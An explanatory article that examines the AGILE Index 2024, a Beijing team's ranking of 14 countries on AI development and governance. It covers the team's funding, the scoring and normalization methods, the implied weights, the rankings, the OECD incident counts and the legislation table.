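# The AGILE Index 2024: countries covered, release and findings of the first edition

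## Who made the report, which countries it covers and how it was released

The AGILE Index (AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index) compares countries on how far they have developed artificial intelligence and how they govern it. AI governance means the laws, strategies, public bodies and standards that states use to try to steer the technology and limit its harms. A Beijing team led by Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, began the project in 2023 and released the first edition in February 2024, but posted the text to a preprint server only a year later. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scored 14 countries on 39 indicators and ranked the United States first and China second. The second edition, *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), came out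 in July 2025. It scored 40 countries on 43 indicators and ranked China first and the United States second.

### The team and its funding

The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence (CLAI) and the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance produced the first edition. Zeng heads both and is the founding director of CLAI. The International Research Center is part of the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national research academy. A central-government research program, the National Science and Technology Major Project, funded the first edition under grant 2022ZD0116202. The same grant supported the second edition, along with funds from Beijing's municipal science and technology commission. Two newer Beijing bodies that Zeng also leads joined as partners for the second edition, an institute for AI safety and governance and a laboratory for "safe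 AI and superalignment".

Zeng also held several advisory posts when the first edition came out. Zeng joined the UN Secretary-General's new advisory body on AI on 26 October 2023, a little over three months before the release, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023). In China, Zeng sat on the board of the National Governance Committee of Next Generation AI, according to *Yi Zeng*, a profile on the UN Institute for Disarmament Research's site. The profile also mentions expert groups on AI ethics at UNESCO and the World Health Organization.

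A Chinese state program paid for a ranking that included China, and the lead author sat on a Chinese national committee for AI governance. These ties don't show that anyone tilted a score, and the first edition did put the United States ahead, but they make it worth knowing where the team had room for judgment. Most of the raw figures came from outside sources, including the OECD (an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries), the World Bank, polling firms, publication databases and the British news company Tortoise Media. For ten of the 39 indicators, Zeng and colleagues cite their own survey, done with help from local experts. All ten belong to the pillar on governance instruments, where they make up two thirds of the indicators. They cover questions such as whether a government has issued AI principles or whether a country has a national law on AI. Anyone can check the answers, but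 they depend heavily on what the team counts as a principle or a law. Its list of national legislation "pertaining" to AI, for example, includes India's Information Technology Act of 2000.

### The design principle and the four pillars

The index is based on the principle that "the level of governance should match the level of development." On this view, a country with many AI companies, researchers and deployed systems needs more rules and institutions than a country with few. In the second edition, Zeng and colleagues add that governance should adapt as AI moves through phases of innovation, so that a country can benefit from the technology while containing new risks.

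The principle that governance should match development is open to dispute. A country with hardly any AI industry may still import many foreign systems and so have the risks without the development. One could also argue that rules should come before the technology. In addition, none of the index's 39 indicators measures the match between governance and development. The total score is an average of four parts, one of which is development, so a country can raise its total by building more AI without improving its governance.

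Zeng and colleagues call the four parts pillars. Each pillar contains several dimensions, and each dimension contains between one and four indicators.

| Pillar | Dimensions | Indicators | Example of an indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development level | 3 | 9 | Number of granted AI patents, in total and per head |
| Governance environment | 2 | 3 | Number of recorded AI incidents, in total and relative to GDP |
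| Governance instruments | 7 | 15 | Whether the country has released an AI strategy |
| Governance effectiveness | 6 | 12 | Ratio of men to women among authors of AI papers |

Half of the governance environment pillar covers AI incidents, which are reported cases of harm or risk involving an AI system. More incidents lower a country's score, on the reasoning that they make governance more urgent. The other half covers general capacity to govern, which the team measured using World Bank ratings and a measure of progress toward the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

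To ground the framework internationally, the team linked every dimension to UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. All of the 14 countries except the United States, which had left UNESCO, signed that text at the end of 2021. Some dimensions match it more closely than others. Under Article 50, states should introduce frameworks for assessing the impact of AI systems, and the impact assessment dimension records whether they have done so. Article 64 calls for standards with measurable levels of safety and transparency, which is close to what the standards and certification dimension covers. The development pillar matches the text much less closely. Its industry scale dimension counts company funding, start-ups and stock-market listings, while the corresponding Article 117 concerns agreements among governments, universities, employers and unions to close skills gaps.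 Zeng and colleagues claim only that the articles they chose "most closely correspond" to each dimension. The Recommendation supports much of the governance side of the index, but it gives little basis for ranking countries by AI funding.

### The 14 countries

The team sorted its countries into two groups:

- The high-income group consists of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) together with Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.
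- The BRICS group consists of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, the members before the bloc expanded.

The high-income and BRICS groups overlapped by the time of the release, because the United Arab Emirates had joined BRICS on 1 January 2024. The team kept the country in the high-income group.

Zeng and colleagues call the 14 countries "representative". The 14 are central to AI and, by the team's count, accounted for 83% of the AI incidents reported in 2023 whose origin was known. But they represent the world's countries much less well. South Africa is the only African country and Brazil the only Latin American one, and no low-income country is included. The European Union does not appear as a unit, although its rules apply in three of the 14. The list also omits several rich countries with strong AI sectors, including South Korea, Israel and the Netherlands.

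The second edition shows some of what the first may have missed by leaving countries out. In the first, the United Kingdom, France and Japan stood out for taking part in international AI governance. In the second, Zeng and colleagues name France, Japan and South Korea as the most involved, but the first edition did not cover South Korea. They also describe countries where AI research and application have run ahead of laws and policy, which is the mismatch that the design principle warns against. Their examples are Ireland, Israel and New Zealand, none of which the first edition covered. The second edition covers 40 countries, but the team compares only high-income and middle-income states, so the poorest are still left out.

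At the time, UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), a procedure for judging how prepared a country is to govern AI, concentrated on small island states, Africa and Latin America. It had not yet reached the leading AI powers, which the AGILE Index covered. Partly for this reason, Zeng and colleagues describe the two projects as complementary.

### Release and versions

The report gives its original release date as Sunday 4 February 2024. The state-run Global Times put the release a day later. Its article *Chinese researchers release AI governance index, with China ranking in first echelon* (2024), published on Tuesday 6 February, said the release was "on Monday". Zhao (2024) called the index "recently published" in *Index reflects nation's strength in AI governance*, which appeared on 17 February in China Daily, another state newspaper. Neither article names a launch event or venue,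 so the team may simply have put the report online and briefed reporters.

The team posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv more than a year later, on 21 February 2025, and then replaced it three times. The version of 4 March was still titled *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index)* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), without a year. The team added "2024" to the title on 17 July, nine days after releasing a preview of the second edition, presumably to distinguish the two editions.

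The paper's incident count stops at 1 January 2024 and some of its publication figures end in 2022, so a reader who finds it listed under 2025 may think the data are more recent than they are. The text in circulation is a revised version, numbered 1.0.2c. The revisions do not seem to have changed the figures that China Daily quoted on China's development and research, since the current version still gives China's share of data centers as 2.5% and its share of AI governance publications in 2021 as 23.1%.

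### How the press presented it and what Zeng said

Both newspapers led with China. The Global Times headline placed the country in the "first echelon", and the article reported that it came second only to the United States. Zhao opened with China's leading role in AI development and its good performance in governance, then gave scores of 68.5 for China and slightly above 70 for the United States. Both newspapers also reported weaknesses. Zhao wrote that China ranked ninth of the 14 countries for data centers, and Zeng told Global Times that the country had to make up for shortcomings in computing power and data infrastructure and do more for start-ups.

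Later coverage lost some of that balance. Asia News Network's *AI index ranking reflects China's strength in AI governance* (2024) reprinted the China Daily article on 19 February. The Emirati state news agency WAM then produced its own summary, which the Dubai radio station Dubai Eye ran as *China emerges as leader in AI development and governance*. China's second-place ranking appeared only in the body of that article.

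In interviews, Zeng talked mostly about cooperation. "No country can solve the development and governance issues of AI alone," Zeng told Global Times, adding that any attempt at dominance or hegemony in AI safety and governance came from a poor understanding of the risks. Zeng wanted global governance with the United Nations at its core, and said that states with conflicting values and regulatory models could build "interfaces" between their policies while respecting each other's sovereignty over development and governance. When Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, said at Davos that China and Europe had no "common language" on AI governance, Zeng responded that the claim clearly lacked common sense.

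The index offers some support here, though less than the coverage implied. Both newspapers cited its finding that researchers in China, the United Kingdom and the United States often write papers on AI governance together. Joint papers show that academics cooperate, but their governments may not. Zeng and colleagues provide better evidence when they record who signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on AI safety from the summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. Both China and the European Union signed it. Jourová could reply that signing one broad declaration is very different from agreeing on actual rules.

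### Was it the first index of its kind?

Global Times called AGILE "reportedly the world's first comprehensive quantitative assessment index specifically for AI governance", without saying who had reported this. The claim can be partly checked against the appendix to the first edition, where Zeng and colleagues compare AGILE with six related projects. They say that Tortoise Media's Global AI Index deals mainly with AI capability, and that the readiness index of the consultancy Oxford Insights looks at how governments use AI and leaves out legislation and ethical norms. They find the OECD's Going Digital Toolkit only loosely relevant, since many of its indicators concern the internet. Stanford University's AI Vibrancy tool covers development and effectiveness. UNESCO's RAM is the closest in theme, but at the time it had produced only a method and no scores.

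The remaining index, the AI and Democratic Values Index, is the main difficulty for the newspaper's claim. The Center for AI and Digital Policy writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) that it published "the first worldwide assessment of AI policies and practices" in 2021. That assessment rated and ranked 30 countries on 12 metrics of alignment with democratic values, and the index for 2023 covered 80. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this index deals with the governance environment and governance instruments, but object that its focus is narrow. They also mistakenly link the center to the "European council", but it is an independent non-profit organization in Washington.

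Their comparison could hardly have been unfavorable to AGILE, because they graded each project from 0 to 3 on AGILE's own dimensions and defined a 3 as strong alignment with AGILE's criteria. Under those headings, an index gets no credit for measuring things AGILE leaves out, such as public participation in policy-making.

The rest of the claim depends on the word "comprehensive". AGILE does combine incidents, laws, public opinion and research output in one score, which none of the six did in the same way. But a quarter of that score measures AI development, so the index is not "specifically" for governance. Much of its material also comes from the projects it was meant to improve on, including Tortoise's index, which supplies data for 14 of the 39 indicators. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (October 2025) described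 AGILE as "the latest addition" to a field that already included the Oxford Insights, Stanford and Tortoise indexes. In the second edition, Zeng and colleagues dropped the grades and only summarized what the other indexes had changed.

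## How the scores are calculated, and why the United States and China led

Zeng and colleagues sorted the first edition's 14 countries into four tiers by total score out of 100, with cut-offs at 60, 50 and 40 points.

| Rank | Country | Score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | 72.3 | 1 |
| 2 | China | 68.5 | 1 |
| 3 | Singapore | 66.4 | 1 |
| 4 | Canada | 64.9 | 1 |
| 5 | Germany | 62.6 | 1 |
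| 6 | United Kingdom | 61.4 | 1 |
| 7 | Japan | 56.5 | 2 |
| 8 | France | 55.3 | 2 |
| 9 | Italy | 49.4 | 3 |
| 9 | United Arab Emirates | 49.4 | 3 |
| 11 | India | 48.1 | 3 |
| 12 | Russia | 42.7 | 3 |
| 13 | Brazil | 37.9 | 4 |
| 14 | South Africa | 34.4 | 4 |

The tier cut-offs are round numbers, but each happens to fall in a gap of about five or six points between scores. India and Russia share a tier even though their scores are 5.4 points apart. In the first tier, countries with adjacent ranks from China down to the United Kingdom differ by only 1.2 to 2.3 points, so small changes in data or method could reorder them.

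### From raw figures to scores

The raw material includes counts of patents, World Bank ratings and yes-or-no answers about laws and strategies. The answers are easy to convert. On the legislation questions, for example, a country gets 100 for a full law and 0 for none, and partial data protection rules for AI earn 50. Counts and ratings need normalization, which means converting them to a common scale from 0 to 100. The simple version is:

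score = 50 + 25 × (value − mean) / standard deviation

A country at the mean, the average of all the countries, scores 50, and one a standard deviation above it scores 75. The standard deviation measures how widely the countries spread around the mean. The team limits scores to between 0 and 100. The accompanying text says the formula divides by the "statistical variance", but only dividing by the standard deviation reproduces the published figures.

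Zeng and colleagues illustrate the problem with this formula using counts of important machine-learning systems. The mean is 32.1 and the standard deviation 67.0, so China, with 44 systems, gets 50 + 25 × (44 − 32.1) / 67.0, or 54. The United States has 255 systems, which raises the standard deviation so much that every country with six systems or fewer scores between 38 and 40. A linear scale with the US figure set to 100 puts 83 points between the United States and China, a sixfold difference, but only 16 between China and Japan, a 22-fold difference.

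The team therefore uses "percentile-fit" normalization, which repeats the simple formula in four rounds. After each round, the highest-scoring countries keep their scores and leave the pool, and the team recalculates the mean and standard deviation for the rest.

| Country | Systems | Simple formula | Linear scale | Percentile-fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 255 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| United Kingdom | 54 | 58 | 21 | 74 |
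| Canada | 48 | 56 | 19 | 68 |
| China | 44 | 54 | 17 | 65 |
| Germany | 17 | 44 | 7 | 49 |
| Japan | 2 | 39 | 1 | 15 |

The written description leaves out a step in which the team seems to have multiplied second-round scores by three quarters, third-round scores by a half and fourth-round scores by a quarter. Once the United States has left the pool, the other 13 countries have a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of about 20, which would give China 86. China's published score is 65, three quarters of that, and the other final scores fit the same pattern. Japan stays in the pool until the last round, where its score is reduced from 59 to 15.

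The result is close to a logarithmic scale, on which equal ratios count as equal distances. A logarithmic scale running from 0 for one system to 100 for 255 systems would give China 68 and Japan 13. This approach is sensible for such lopsided data, though a plain logarithm would have been easier to explain. It affects the ranking by shrinking the US lead over China, the United Kingdom and Canada, and by lowering Japan's score by 24 points compared with the simple formula. It also makes tiny counts matter, since India gets 19 points for three systems and Japan gets 15 for two.

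For most measures of size, the team normalizes both the total and its ratio to population or GDP, then averages the two. A country that scores 5 on the total and 3 on the ratio gets 4. Per-head ratios raise the scores of small countries such as Singapore and lower those of China and India, which each have more than a billion people.

The team then averages indicators into dimensions, dimensions into pillars and pillars into the total. Along the way it re-centers the dimension scores on 50, except those based on survey answers, and subtracts the score for AI incidents, which count against a country, from 100. The published figures are consistent with the last averaging step, since the high-income group's four pillar averages (58, 65, 72 and 44) have a mean of 59.8, the same as the average of its nine total scores. However, if both dimensions of the governance environment pillar were centered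 on 50, the pillar should average about 50 across the 14 countries. The published group averages imply about 61, so the written method is not quite enough to reproduce the scores.

### How the team filled gaps in the data

When one source has no figure for a country, the team uses the average of the other sources for the same indicator. When a whole indicator is missing, the team enters a provisional score of 50, calculates the dimension score and notes roughly where the country would rank. It then replaces the 50 with the average score of countries ranked nearby.

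This amounts to assuming that a country's missing score would be close to the scores of the countries ranked near it. Zeng and colleagues write that experiments showed the method keeps filled-in values from pushing a country too far up or down, but they do not give the results or list which scores they filled in. Some scores must be missing, since their chart of public attitudes to AI has figures for only 12 of the 14 countries.

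In the second edition, Zeng and colleagues changed the procedure. They multiply the country's figure from the previous year by the average growth across all countries. If there is no earlier figure, they use the country's own scores for related items.

### The implied weights

Zeng and colleagues use plain averages at every level. The pillars count equally but contain different numbers of dimensions, so the dimensions have very different weights.

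| Part of the index | Share of the total score |
|---|---|
| AI incidents | 1/8 (12.5%) |
| General capacity to govern | 1/8 (12.5%) |
| Each of the three development dimensions | 1/12 (8.3%) |
| Each of the six effectiveness dimensions | 1/24 (4.2%) |
| Each of the seven instruments dimensions, including legislation | 1/28 (3.6%) |

The single indicator for AI incidents counts three and a half times as much as all four indicators for AI legislation combined. A national AI law is one of those four and contributes 1/112 of the total score, less than 1%. The number of data centers, at 1/24, also counts for more than the four combined. Zeng and colleagues don't argue for these weights, which are strange for an index of AI governance and look like a by-product of how many headings each pillar has.

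Whatever its nominal weight, an indicator affects the ranking only if countries score differently on it. Nearly all of the 14 countries had an AI strategy, so that question had little effect. Only five had AI standards, and that question is the only one in its dimension. If yes counts as 100 and no as 0, having standards adds 3.6 points to a country's total score, the same as the gap between China in second place and Canada in fourth.

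### Scores relative to the 14 countries

Except on yes-or-no items, a country's score depends on which other countries are in the sample, because the mean and standard deviation are calculated from all of them. In the machine-learning example, removing the United States raises China's score under the simple formula from 54 to 86, although China's number of systems stays the same. If every country doubled its number of systems, no score would change. The United States' total of 72.3 therefore doesn't mean that it has achieved 72% of good AI governance, and a difference between a country's 2024 and 2025 totals doesn't by itself show progress or decline.

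Zeng and colleagues don't give error ranges for the totals or test how the ranking would change under other weights, another normalization or a different set of countries. This matters a lot for the order within the first tier, though hardly for the gap between Germany and South Africa, so little can be concluded from Singapore's 1.5-point lead over Canada. The World Economic Forum has argued that such an index is valuable for revealing gaps and opportunities, not for ranking countries, and the small margins here support that view.

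### Why the United States and China came out on top

The United States owes much of its first place to AI development. Zeng and colleagues compare each country's share of eight totals: research papers, researchers, patents, machine-learning systems, supercomputing power, data centers, company funding and start-ups. The United States accounts for more than a third of the papers and researchers, and over half of many of the other totals.

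Despite this dominance, the United States leads by only 3.8 points because scores are capped at 100, the percentile-fit method narrows large differences, and the development pillar makes up only a quarter of the total. In the machine-learning example, China has 17% as many systems as the United States but gets 65% of the US score. The United States also loses points on the governance environment pillar because of its many recorded incidents.

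China came second on five of the eight development measures, with shares from 10% to 33%. By elimination, these are papers, researchers, patents, funding and start-ups. It was third in supercomputing power with 9%, just behind Japan. Zeng and colleagues also rank it third for machine-learning systems, about level with the United Kingdom, but the counts in their worked example put it fourth, behind Canada as well. The example may use only one of the indicator's three sources.

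China was weak in data centers. The 14 countries had just over 3,000, so China's 2.5% share comes to about 75, compared with roughly 240 in the United Kingdom. These counts are a poor measure of computing power because they ignore the size of each site and include only colocation centers, which rent space to outside customers. They also come from an online directory, which may list Chinese sites less completely than British ones.

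China came close to the United States because of its governance effectiveness as well as its development. Its governance effectiveness score of 82 was the highest of the 14 countries. Its total is the average of four pillar scores, so the other three must average about 64.

### Scores and national income

Zeng and colleagues report a "strong positive correlation" between the total score and GDP per head. The high-income group averaged 59.8, while the BRICS group averaged 46.3, or 40.8 without China. China and India scored well above what their income would suggest, which Zeng and colleagues partly attribute to their unusually high AI development and their good effectiveness scores. The United Arab Emirates scored below what its income would suggest.

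Some of the correlation between income and score is built into the index. A quarter of the score measures AI development, which takes money. Another eighth measures general capacity to govern, and Zeng and colleagues note that high-income countries usually do better on this. They therefore go too far when they conclude from the correlation that development is an indispensable foundation for governance. Testing whether wealth leads to better AI governance would require comparing income with the governance instruments alone.

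The economist Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, compared AGILE with six other indexes of AI readiness, capacity or governance. AGILE's development scores had a correlation of 0.70 with GDP per head, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation was 0.37 for Tortoise Media's research scores and 0.01 for Stanford's. The strength of the link with income therefore depends heavily on how an index measures AI development.

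### How China moved to first place in 2025

China overtook the United States for first place in the second edition. Zeng and colleagues attribute this primarily to a "more lenient policy trend on AI legislation" in the United States. For example, they say the repeal of Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, lowered the US score on one indicator. They add that China had "more consistent and stable AI governance policies".

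US federal policy has shifted toward deregulation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes this shift, even as state legislatures passed a record number of AI-related bills. AGILE counts only national legislation, so state laws do not add to the US score.

But the arithmetic doesn't support the explanation. Legislation is still one of seven dimensions in its pillar, so a country that fell from full marks to zero on legislation would lose 3.6 points, slightly less than the US lead in 2024. The repeal affected only one of the three legislation indicators. Replacing a law in force with a draft lowers that indicator from 100 to 50, which takes 0.6 points off the total. The scoring rules in the preview version also list the United States as an example of a country that scores 100 on this indicator.

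Other changes probably had a larger effect. The team added nine indicators and replaced some of its sources. It also added 26 countries, which shifted every mean and standard deviation. The first edition took its patent figures from Tortoise Media and had China in second place. The second used data from the World Intellectual Property Organization, including a set on generative AI in which China holds 65% of granted patents, and China moved into the lead. China also had about twice as many influential open models as the United States on the sharing platform Hugging Face, where the two had been roughly level a year earlier. Zeng and colleagues don't say how much each change contributed, so the swap in rank is weak evidence that China's governance overtook that of the United States.

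### Does it matter that a Chinese institute ranked China?

The team's state funding may make readers suspicious of China's high rankings, but the published method partly addresses this concern. The ten indicators that the team coded itself carry about 19% of the total weight in the first edition. The other 81% rests on outside data or on counts from public databases, which other researchers could repeat. A team determined to put China first could probably still have used that 19% to close the 3.8-point gap between the top two countries, but the United States came first. One of the team's judgment calls even helped the United States, since it counted Biden's executive order as national AI legislation although Congress had passed no general AI law.

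The US first place in 2024 is weaker evidence of impartiality than it looks, because a team could favor China by several points without changing the top spot. It could also do this by choosing measures that favor China, even if it coded every answer correctly. For example, counting public trust in AI as a sign of effective governance favors China, because surveys find the most trust there. Nothing in the report suggests that the team chose its measures for this reason, but checking the data can't show whether it did.

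Chinese state backing doesn't automatically put China first, since other Chinese institutions have ranked the United States ahead of it. 刘's *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (2026), in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reported on an AI innovation index from the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China. That index gave the United States 78.44 points and China 60.49, and the United States has led it in all seven years. China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026) covered a governance index of 40 countries that also ranked the United States ahead of China. It came from a center at Fudan University that the central government supports.

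The US position varied by only four places across the seven indexes that Levy Yeyati examined, while China's varied by 31. China came second in the Tortoise and Stanford indexes but much lower in those of Oxford Insights and the International Monetary Fund, which look more at how well governments and societies can adopt AI and adapt to it. AGILE takes much of its data from Tortoise, so the agreement between them is not independent support. The Global Index on Responsible AI, which covers 138 countries and focuses on human rights, found the Netherlands and Germany the most exemplary, according to Aix-Marseille University. China's second place in AGILE thus depends much more on what the team chose to measure than the US first place does, and that would be true wherever the team was based.

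## Where the report found gaps between AI development and governance

The United States and China had the highest totals, but both did badly on the governance environment pillar, which combines recorded AI incidents with general capacity to govern. Zeng and colleagues use differences on this pillar to sort the first edition's countries into three types:

- China, the United States and the United Kingdom had high totals but weak governance environments.
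- Singapore, Canada, Germany, Japan and France scored fairly evenly on all four pillars.
- India, Brazil, Italy and the United Arab Emirates did better on the governance environment but had low totals.

The written description names only 12 of the 14 countries, leaving out Russia and South Africa. Zeng and colleagues interpret the weak environments of China, the United States and the United Kingdom as a sign of pressure. They say these countries have developed AI and invested heavily in governing it, but face far greater challenges than the others.

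The types depend less on laws and institutions than one might expect. China, the United States and the United Kingdom also had the three largest shares of recorded incidents, which largely explains why their environments were rated weak. Countries that build and use a lot of AI will probably have more incidents even if they govern it well.

The other half of the pillar, which Zeng and colleagues call governance readiness, doesn't concern AI. It includes World Bank ratings of political stability, the rule of law, control of corruption and digital government. For a high-income country, the United States did poorly on readiness, but it still had the highest total score. Zeng and colleagues take this as an encouraging sign that any country can excel at AI governance. But it may only show that readiness, which makes up an eighth of the score, has too little weight to keep a country from coming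 first.

### The rise in recorded AI incidents

The first edition's main evidence that governance has fallen behind AI development is a count of incidents from an OECD monitor. By 1 January 2024, the monitor held 7,198 reports. Of these, 4,409 (61%) came from 2023, about 12 times as many as in 2022. The count rose at least fourfold in each of the 14 countries, and the largest increase was more than 70-fold. Zeng and colleagues conclude that governance urgently needs to catch up with the technology.

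The monitor finds its cases in the news. The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes the method used until November 2024, which produced the first edition's figures. Software processed more than 150,000 English-language articles a day and picked out sentences that mentioned two named things, such as Tesla and its Autopilot system. A language model then classified each sentence by whether it described an AI incident involving them. The definition of AI was broad enough to include a simple statistical credit score. The monitor also counted hazards, meaning potential or hypothetical harms.

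In the OECD's tests, 89% of the cases the model flagged were correct. The share was probably lower in practice, because real incidents made up a much larger part of the test examples than of ordinary news. The model was much worse at identifying the type of harm, with an accuracy score of 57%.

A count like this rises when AI does more harm, but also when journalists write more about AI. Both probably happened in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. According to a note on the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards in early December 2026, these have fallen as a share of all AI news. The trend therefore depends heavily on whether one adjusts for the amount of coverage, though the note doesn't settle what happened in 2023.

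The monitor's recent entries also show that a warning can count as a hazard, though it is very different from an accident. On 5 December 2026, the entries included serious warnings from the head of the British intelligence service MI6 about catastrophic AI risks and from the investor Jaan Tallinn that unregulated AI could lead to human extinction.

The AI Incident Database, which has human editors, shows rapid growth in incidents, but far less than a 12-fold rise in one year. It recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, then 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026). The OECD monitor recorded 435 cases in January 2026 alone, more than the database did in all of 2025. Stanford HAI considers the edited records higher in quality, but slower to appear and skewed toward English-language media and prominent cases.

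The OECD's incident count for 2023 may have changed since the first edition, which gave 4,409. In the second edition, Zeng and colleagues write that incidents rose by about 4,000, or 104%, in 2024, which implies roughly 3,850 in 2023. One likely reason for the difference is that the OECD changed its method. Since November 2024 it has used larger language models to sort whole news events into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. It has also been reclassifying older cases in the same way.

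Reported AI incidents increased in 2023. The 12-fold figure is a reasonable measure of how much more often the news linked AI to harm or danger, but it is a poor estimate of how much the harm grew.

### Where the incidents happened

The first edition attributes 1,681 of the 4,409 incidents in 2023 to the 14 countries. That is 38% of all incidents and 83% of the roughly 2,025 with an identified origin. The other 2,384 or so, more than half of the total, had no identified origin. Many of these may also have come from the 14 countries, so their true share of all incidents could be much higher than 38%.

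The two editions give very different figures for the United States, but they use different bases:

| | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| US share of incidents | 67% | 31% |
| Source | Other incident databases | OECD monitor |
| Compared with | Incidents involving the 14 countries | All incidents in 2023 |

The 31% US share was probably calculated from a total that includes the many cases with no known country, which lowers it. If so, the figures are compatible. Thirty-one percent of 4,409 is about 1,370 incidents, or 81% of the 1,681 assigned to the 14 countries. Using the lower 2023 total implied by the second edition gives about 71%, close to the 67% from the other databases, but this is only a rough check because it mixes two versions of the data.

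In the first edition, China followed the United States with 9.3% of the incidents, the United Kingdom had 6.5% and India 3.7%. Italy had only 0.4% and the United Arab Emirates 0.2%, which helps explain why they did better on the governance environment. The US share fell to 27% in 2024 on the second edition's measure, because incidents elsewhere more than doubled while US incidents rose by 80%.

These shares are weak evidence about where AI causes the most harm. An editor of the AI Incident Database (2026) warned readers not to treat a concentration of cases in a country as a measure of how often harm occurs there. A recent batch contained many cases from Kosovo because the editor had looked closely at local coverage of manipulated media around an election. The same problem affects AGILE, which gives countries a higher score for fewer recorded incidents. A country can gain points because its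 AI systems cause less harm, but also because its journalists rarely investigate them or because those journalists write in a language that the databases cover poorly. Zeng and colleagues call for more research into why the US share is so large, but they still include the counts in the score.

### Which governance instruments countries had

The governance instruments pillar is closer to what most people mean by AI governance. Most of the 14 countries had an AI strategy, and all nine high-income countries had both a strategy and a governing body. Other instruments were less common:

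| Instrument | Countries out of 14 |
|---|---|
| AI principles | 10 |
| Tools for assessing the ethics or impact of AI | 6 |
| AI standards | 5 |
| National laws "pertaining" to AI | 4 |

Only the United States and Canada had all five non-legal instruments: a strategy, a governing body, principles, an assessment tool and standards. Governments mostly adopted strategies, governing bodies and principles between 2017 and 2020, then turned to standards, assessments and laws. Zeng and colleagues identify these later instruments as the main area for improvement. This finding is more useful than the three country types because a government can use it to see what it lacks.

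The counts miss some governance above the national level. France and Italy, for example, had no national AI principles, partly because the European Union's ethics guidelines already covered both countries.

The questions also record whether an instrument exists, but cover little about how well it works. In March 2023, for example, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop using ChatGPT to process the personal data of people in Italy, and lifted the order about a month later. Few regulators had acted as forcefully against a major AI product, yet Italy came joint ninth of the 14 countries. Zeng and colleagues write that the governance effectiveness pillar will reflect the quality of implementation, but that pillar has no indicator for investigations, penalties or court cases.

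### The five entries in the legislation table

Zeng and colleagues list five pieces of national legislation, four that they treat as enacted and one draft:

- The US entry is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It mainly gave instructions to federal agencies, and a later president could cancel it without Congress. President Trump did so in January 2025.
- China's entry is its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images and other content, so they are not a general AI law. In the second edition, Zeng and colleagues say that China was still drafting one.
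- France's entry is the Law for a Digital Republic of 2016. It deals with open government data and requires transparency about algorithms used by public bodies. France also comes under the EU's AI Act, a much broader law that entered into force in August 2024.
- India's entry is the Information Technology Act of 2000, a general law on online activity and electronic communications. It can apply to AI, but lawmakers did not write it for that purpose.
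- Canada's entry is the draft Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the government introduced in 2022 as part of a larger bill. The draft lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, so it never became law.

Only the American and Chinese entries were both in effect and specifically about AI when the first edition came out, and the American one is no longer in effect. The number of countries with an AI law was two or four, depending on how strictly one defines "AI law". The team's choices are also hard to reconcile with each other. If India's general technology law counts, similar laws in other countries probably should too. Zeng and colleagues say that both France and Germany deal with AI through broader digital laws, but list only France.

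The table's descriptions are also uneven. The French and Indian laws are described neutrally, while the Chinese measures are described as showing an "unwavering commitment to ethical AI practices." This praises a government's intentions, which the existence of a regulation can't establish.

The effect on the scores was probably small because each legislation indicator carries little weight. Full marks for a national AI law also required a comprehensive law covering everything from algorithms to social impacts, and Zeng and colleagues say no country had one. A separate indicator gave 100 points for either partial legislation or a late-stage draft, so Canada's unfinished bill could earn as much as China's binding measures.

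Zeng and colleagues tightened the rules for scoring legislation in the second edition. A law now counts as a general AI law only if it is specifically about AI, which normally rules out information technology laws like India's. Rules for a single area, such as generative AI or self-driving cars, have their own indicator. A law that a country has passed but not yet put into effect, as in South Korea at the time, earns the same 50 points as a draft. EU members get full marks for the AI Act, although the first edition had excluded regional laws. The new definitions are clearer, but they make the two editions' legislation scores hard to compare.

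### Does the index measure its own principle?

Zeng and colleagues want governance to match development because too little governance can harm society and too much can stifle innovation. The total score can't show either problem because it averages development with governance. Suppose one country scores 90 for development and 50 on each of the other three pillars, while another scores 60 on all four. Both total 60, even though development is 40 points ahead of governance in the first country and level with it in the second.

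The published group averages can't fill this gap by simple subtraction:

| Group | Development level | Governance instruments |
|---|---|---|
| High-income group | 58 | 72 |
| BRICS group | 30 | 50 |
| All 14 countries (calculated from the groups) | 48 | 64 |

Scores for instruments are higher than scores for development throughout the table, by 14 points in the high-income group and 20 in the BRICS group. These differences don't show that governance is ahead of development, because the two pillars use different scales. Development scores average close to 50 by design, while the average for instruments is high whenever most countries can answer yes to the questions. Adding another easy question would raise that average without improving governance.

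Comparing each group with the 14-country average is somewhat better. The high-income group is 10 points above average on development and 8 on governance instruments, while the BRICS group is 18 points below on development and 14 on instruments. On this rough measure, instrument scores broadly follow development scores, and neither group stands out as badly governed for its level of AI development. Group averages can still hide large gaps in individual countries, especially in the BRICS group, where China's AI sector is far larger than the other members'.

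The team could have gone further by plotting each country's instruments score against its development score and measuring how far it fell from the general trend. This would have identified countries with unusually few rules for their level of AI development. However, it would still have treated the average country as well matched, so it could not have shown whether AI had developed faster than governance in all 14 countries. That would require an independent standard for how much governance a given level of AI needs, which the index doesn't have.

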